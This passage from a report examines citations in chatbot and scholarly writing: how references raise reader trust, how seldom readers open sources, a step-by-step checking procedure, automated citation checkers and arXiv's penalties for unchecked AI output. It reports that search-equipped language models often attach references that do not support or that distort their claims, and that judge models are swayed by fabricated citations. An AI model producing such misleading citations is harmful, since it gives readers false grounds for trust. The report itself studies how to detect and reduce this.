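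An author has to find a candidate source and then compare it with the claim. Association is a reasonable way for a person or a program to find candidates, and it would hardly matter that a name came up by habit if someone then opened the work and found the supporting passage. The second step establishes whether the source supports the claim. A scholar who remembers Kitchin's 2017 paper and cites it without rereading it has skipped that step, just as a model writing from memory has. Contrasting statistical machines with logical people is therefore a mistake, because it merges the two steps, and it matters more who checked the source against the claim and how well.

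Garfield's list also included giving credit, and a source can support a claim without being the work that deserves credit for it. A review article that accurately reports someone else's discovery, for example, would pass a check for support. Radu and Rocher point out that research led by women already receives fewer citations than comparable research led by men, and that misattribution does the most harm to underrepresented scholars. To protect them, an author has to ask who made the discovery first as well as whether the source supports the claim.

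## What readers infer from a reference and how to check it

Most readers open few of the sources in a reference list, but a reference still makes them more likely to believe the sentence it is attached to. This is reasonable when the author is careful. Careful authors look for evidence for their claims. They usually find some if a claim is true, and they often cut a false claim because they find none. A reference from such an author therefore suggests that the author searched for evidence and found it, even if the reader never opens the source.

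Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the size of the effect:

odds after = odds before × P(reference | claim is true) / P(reference | claim is false)

The odds that a claim is true are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose a reader starts at 50%, which is odds of 1, and the author gives a reference for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Seeing a reference multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.20 = 4, so they become 4 to 1 and the reader's belief rises to 80%. Now suppose a language model, whose references may look identical to the author's, gives one for 95% of its true claims and 90% of its false ones. Seeing a reference then multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and the belief rises from 50% to about 51%.

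With these invented numbers, a missing reference is more informative than a present one in the model's writing. The model omits references for 5% of true claims and 10% of false ones, so a reader who is 50% confident in a claim should drop to 33% on seeing that it has no reference.

Opening the source restores most of the lost information. Suppose the source a model cites supports the sentence in 80% of cases where the claim is true and 20% of cases where it is false. If a reader checks and finds support, the odds that the claim is true are (0.95 × 0.80) / (0.90 × 0.20) = 0.76 / 0.18, or about 4.2 to 1, which corresponds to a belief of 81%. Nearly all of that evidence comes from checking the source rather than from the presence of a reference.

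Chatbots differ in how often they cite, and the ones that cite most are not the most accurate. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest citation rate of the models tested, 84.7%, but ranked third for accuracy, at 93.7%. GPT-5 had the second-highest citation rate, 97.8%, but ranked fifth for accuracy, at 85.0%. These figures compare different models, but applying Bayes' rule would require separate citation rates for a single model's true and false claims.

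### Whether readers discount empty citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, ran an experiment in March 2024 in which 303 people each put ten questions of their own to a website. ChatGPT wrote the answers, cut to three sentences. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five, as bracketed numbers that revealed a web address when the mouse hovered over them. For about half of the people who saw citations, the addresses came from other participants' questions and had nothing to do with the answer. (Even the valid citations were post-rationalised, since the website found them by searching Google for the finished answer.)

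On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations was not statistically significant.

According to the paper's abstract, the gain held even when the citations were random, but the evidence for this is weak. In the main regression, having citations added 0.39 points and having random ones took away 0.27, leaving a net gain of 0.13. The standard error of that net gain is about 0.1, by a rough calculation from the group sizes and the spread of the ratings, so it could easily be due to chance. The analysis also treated ten ratings from the same person as independent, which makes all the results look more certain than they are.

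The loss of 0.27 points is also odd. Participants could discover that the addresses were random only by hovering over the citations, which they did in just 193 of 1,976 cited answers. Random citations that people checked had an average trust of 7.55, which is not low enough to reduce the whole group's average by that much when so few answers were involved. Some of the gap probably reflects differences between the people in the two groups. The experiment does provide fairly good evidence that a citation raises trust a little and that few people look at where it leads.

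A much larger dataset points the same way. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes between March and May 2025 on a website where users compared answers from two anonymous models with web search. To see which features went with winning, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which in this case comes to

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where x is the difference between the two models' general strength plus a coefficient times the difference in some feature, such as the number of citations. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209. If two answers are otherwise equal, one extra unit on the normalised citation scale therefore raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%.

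For roughly 800 conversations, a language model judged whether each cited page supported the claim, was irrelevant to it or contradicted it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so voters rewarded both almost equally. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Among the irrelevant cases, Miroyan and colleagues found tangential sources and claims that deviated subtly from the page. Many of these cases would count as misaligned citations in this report.

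Miroyan and colleagues stress that the analysis is correlational. Voters also preferred longer answers, with a coefficient of 0.334, and longer answers have room for more citations of every kind, so some of the apparent preference for irrelevant citations may come from a preference for length.

Visible sources seem to affect people's impressions mainly while they don't know whether an answer is right. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users one example each of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with source icons, some with a statement of confidence and some with neither. The icons and the confidence statements both had a small effect on first impressions, but it disappeared once the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct. In an interview for the same project, a 17-year-old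 said a link made it seem as if the chatbot "actually went in and did research", an inference that would be justified if a careful human author had supplied the reference.

### How often people open the source

The best behavioural data come from Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of many search pages. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 American adults who agreed to let software record it. In a much smaller study, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students put questions to nine chatbots and judge the accuracy of the answers.

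Other researchers asked people what they do. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports how often people in 27 of the surveyed markets say they click through to news sources. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a British survey for an association of online publishers.

| Study | Behaviour | Rate |
|---|---|---|
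| Chapekis and colleagues | Clicked on a source in an AI Overview | 1% of visits to pages with one |
| Ding and colleagues | Hovered over a citation to see its address | 9.8% of answers with citations |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Hovered over a ChatGPT reference | about 22% |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Clicked on a ChatGPT reference | about 12% |
| Reeves | ChatGPT users who say they would click on at least one media link | 26% |
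| Reuters Institute | People who say they always or often click through from a chatbot to news | 4% of everyone asked |

The last figure looks low because it includes people who never use chatbots for news. Only 9% of respondents used them for that purpose. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that the share among those users was 42%, which is consistent with the earlier figures.

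People report far more clicking than the logs record. In Reeves's survey, 34% said they would click on a media link when Google showed an AI Overview, while the recorded rate in America was 1%. The two figures measure different things, since someone who clicks now and then can still ignore the sources on most visits, such as when looking up a shop's opening hours. The 1% is also probably a slight undercount. According to the Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, the team reran the searches in April to see which sources appeared and recorded only the first three, so it could have missed clicks on others. But correcting for that would hardly bring the rate close to 34%.

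Ouyang and Narechania told the students in their pilot to evaluate accuracy, but ChatGPT had the highest engagement of the nine systems. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, including with systems whose references were poor.

People are more likely to check when they already have doubts. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, checking was associated with lower trust, and in the Reuters survey, chatbot users gave verification as a reason for clicking more often than users of search engines or social media did. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it works badly against misaligned citations because a real work on the right subject gives readers little reason for doubt.

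### A checking procedure

To check a citation, a reader can take these steps in order:

1. Find the work. Look up the title, confirm the authors and year, and open the full text if possible. A fabricated reference usually fails here.
2. Locate the passage. Search for the main terms of the claim and for other words the authors might have used, then read around each match. A sentence in the introduction may only be describing somebody else's result.
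3. Restate the claim that the passage would license. Write one sentence beginning "The study found", without copying the wording of the citing text.
4. Compare the two sentences for scope and strength. Scope covers who or what was studied, where, when and under which conditions. Strength is the difference between "may" and "does", or between a correlation and a cause.
5. Ask which obvious works are missing, such as a later correction, a study with the opposite result or the paper that made the discovery first.

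The third step, which readers can do by hand, is to rewrite the citing sentence before looking for evidence. In *Understanding before verifying*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) have a language model do this. The model first removes whatever the reference isn't meant to cover, since authors often add their own examples and conclusions to a cited finding. It then makes "The study" the subject and joins all the remaining claims in one sentence, so that none goes unchecked.

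He and colleagues also name six possible results of the fourth step. A source can be unrelated to the claim or peripheral (on a related topic but never discussing the claim). It can discuss the claim but be misreported, contradict the claim, support it partially, or support it accurately. They count the first four as major errors and partial support as a minor one. In their data, human annotators picked out an average of 7.27 relevant sentences per claim, so finding one matching sentence is rarely enough to check a citation.

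The scope of a cited work is easy to overlook. One case mentioned by He and colleagues is a 1980 letter to *The New England Journal of Medicine* by Porter and Jick, which later authors widely cited as evidence that opioids carry a low risk of addiction. The letter was about hospital patients, so it could not establish the risk for people who take opioids at home for months.

### One citation, checked

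In the introduction to their study of citation preferences, Ando and Harada write, "Too few citations undermine users' ability to verify claims and erode trust". They cite the experiment by Ding and colleagues, and both papers are free to read.

The work exists, though its title ends in "Answers" on its first page and "Responses" in its online record. A program that compares titles might fail to match the two, but a person should recognize them as the same work. The relevant parts are the comparison of zero, one and five citations and the table of average ratings in the supplement.

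In a 2024 online experiment, people rated a chatbot's answers about 0.4 points higher out of 10 when the answers had one or five citations than when they had none.

That sentence overlaps with Ando and Harada's but doesn't match it. "Too few" suggests that trust depends on the number of citations, but the experiment found no significant difference between one and five. "Erode" suggests that trust declines over time, but Ding and colleagues compared separate groups of people. The first half of the claim, about the ability to verify, needs no experiment, because a reader can't check a source that isn't there. Under the labels above, the citation is partially supported.

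*Search Arena* would have been a natural addition to the sentence because it found that users preferred answers with more citations. That finding is directly relevant to "too few", although the paper measured preference, not trust.

In the rest of their sentence, Ando and Harada say that too many citations can reduce satisfaction and make decisions less accurate, and they cite works from 2004 and 2010. Those works are too old to have studied citations in chatbot answers, and a reader would still need to check whether they deal with citations at all or with too much information in general.

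This is a minor problem, because the sentence is a passing remark in an introduction and the study doesn't depend on it. Someone who takes "too few" to mean "none" could call the citation accurate, so two careful readers can disagree even with both texts open.

### What a spot check can detect

Few readers have time to do this for a whole bibliography, but they can learn a good deal by checking a random sample. If a share p of the references is misaligned, the chance that n randomly chosen references include at least one misaligned reference is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for errors in long answers. The highest rate in the table below comes from *Verified Misguidance* (2026), which found that 30.6% of the citations from a set of search-equipped models distorted their sources.

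| Share of references misaligned | 5 checked | 10 checked | 20 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| 30.6% | 84% | 97% | over 99% |

The chance of finding a misaligned reference is slightly better in a short list, because each sound reference the reader rules out raises the share of misaligned ones among the rest. If 8 of 40 references are misaligned, a reader who checks five at random has a 69% chance of finding at least one, and a reader who checks ten has a 92% chance.

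The table's figures apply only if the reader recognises every misaligned citation they check. If 20% of citations are misaligned and a hurried reader recognises only 60% of those, five checks have a 47% chance of finding at least one, instead of 67%.

Finding a few sound references is weak evidence that the rest of the list is sound. If 26% of the list were misaligned, ten checks would still find no problem about 5% of the time, so ten clean checks exclude only rates above about 26% with the usual 95% confidence. To exclude a rate of 5%, a reader would need to find 59 sound references in a row, and many papers have fewer references than that.

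Finding one misaligned citation is little evidence that an author used AI, because human authors in medicine make quotation errors in about 17% of citations. At that rate, a reader who checked ten citations would find at least one error 84% of the time.

Checking a random sample of references is the right way to estimate how reliable the whole list is. A reader deciding whether to believe the main argument should instead start with the two or three references it depends on.

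### Automated checkers

Whether a program could do the checking depends partly on what counts as a correct citation. *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent on CiteME, a set of 130 excerpts from computer-science papers, each with one citation removed. The agent searches a database of papers, looks through their text and picks a work to fill the gap. With the model DeepSeek-R1, it picked the author's original citation 68.1% of the time, compared with 69.2% for people.

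This is impressive, but it measures agreement with an author. An agent scores a point for naming the paper the author cited, even if that paper is wrong, and scores nothing for finding a better one. Because the agent's alternatives might be good, Choi and colleagues had people with a computer-science background judge them. With the model Kimi-K2, the agent matched the author's choice 59.7% of the time but named a work that the judges considered appropriate 71.6% of the time.

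The near-human figure also comes from one field and one model. In a small test on 20 biomedical excerpts, the agent with Kimi-K2 found the reference the author had chosen in only 28.3% of cases.

Choi and colleagues also tried the more obvious method of asking a language model whether a citation is right. Every citation that GPT-4o accepted was correct, but it accepted only 16% to 17% of the correct ones when given the cited paper's abstract, and 36% to 38% when given the full text. It would therefore have warned users about most of the good references. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and the model judges that checked the legal citations described earlier made the opposite error, accepting many citations to the wrong page. So a checker's accuracy on one kind of citation is a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

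Several later tools compare the claim with the source directly. *SemanticCite* (2025) introduced one that works from the full text of the cited paper, with language models small enough for an individual researcher to run. Another tool, by He and colleagues, rewrites the citing sentence before using it to search for evidence. Three experts labelled 1,444 citations, and the researchers kept 144 of these for testing. Compared with the usual method of searching with the raw sentence, the tool raised a standard accuracy score by an average of 12% for one type of classifier and 10% for another. Most of the gain came from finding better evidence. The citations came from information science, and the researchers favoured famous cited articles, so obscure sources may be harder to check.

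*RefVerifier* (2026) is the closest to a tool an editor could use. The program extracts the citations from a manuscript, fetches the sources that are free to read, finds the relevant passages and proposes a verdict for each claim. On real manuscripts, its verdicts agreed with the reference verdicts 71% of the time, and the median run took 11 minutes. Its developers are still working on how it handles subtle overstatements like the one in Ando and Harada's sentence.

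A checker with this accuracy can help a reader decide which sources to read first, but it is not reliable enough to judge whether a citation is misaligned. If 20 of 100 references are misaligned, a checker that classifies 80% of both misaligned and sound references correctly will flag 16 of each, so half of its warnings will be false. Of the 68 references it doesn't flag, only 4, or about 6%, will be misaligned, and a person who checks only the flagged references will have to read 32 sources instead of 100.

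Published scores may also come from tests that are too easy. For one of its test sets, *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning* (2026) describes adding artificial bad citations to real papers. Some pointed to collaborators' papers or other papers in the same journal, and some to unrelated work in other fields. A program can catch the unrelated work by its subject alone, but it could not catch the survey of librarians in the library example that way.

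A citation can also influence a model acting as a judge. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven models true and false claims with real, fabricated or no citations. Adding a citation, real or not, consistently raised the hallucination rate, as the paper defines it, and a fabricated citation attached to a true claim raised it by 3 to 22 percentage points. The journal's prestige made almost no difference. A cautious design would therefore give the judge only the claim and the passage, with names and titles removed.

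### Sanctions and screening

On 14 May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer-science section of the preprint server arXiv, announced penalties for authors who submit unchecked AI output. The Next Web calls this the first formal penalty of its kind from a major preprint platform. According to Economist Writing Every Day, everyone listed as an author on such a paper faces a one-year ban, after which arXiv will take their papers only if another venue has already accepted them. The evidence has to be "incontrovertible", such as references to works that don't exist or a chatbot's offer to make further changes left in the text.

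The rule about responsibility is much broader than the rule about bans. In the posts that Research Information quotes, Dietterich wrote that authors answer for everything in a paper, including "incorrect references", however they produced it. A misaligned citation is surely an incorrect reference, but it would rarely meet the standard of proof for a ban, because it doesn't show that a model wrote anything or that nobody checked the result.

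A misaligned citation is harder to prove than an invented one. If a moderator can't find a cited work, the author can settle the matter by producing it. To prove misalignment, the moderator has to show that no passage in the source supports the sentence, and the author can reply that the reference was only for background or that the moderator has read the claim too strictly. Even the three trained experts who labelled the citations for He and colleagues sometimes disagreed (kappa 0.75).

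Enforcement may be difficult even for invented references. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity specialists welcomed the ban but warned that arXiv might be unable to enforce it at scale.

Publishers' screening has much the same limits. The tools that Nature's journalists described can flag invented, retracted or irrelevant works, but checking whether a work supports a claim requires its text, and many cited works belong to rival publishers. *RefVerifier* describes access to these texts as now a bigger obstacle than the software. It lists legal access to full texts, confidential handling of manuscripts and an agreement about who pays among the things a working service would need.

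Peer review is the remaining safeguard, but in a survey by Xu and colleagues, 23 of 30 reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one in a submission. Of 75 authors who use AI, 13 admitted that they had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them.
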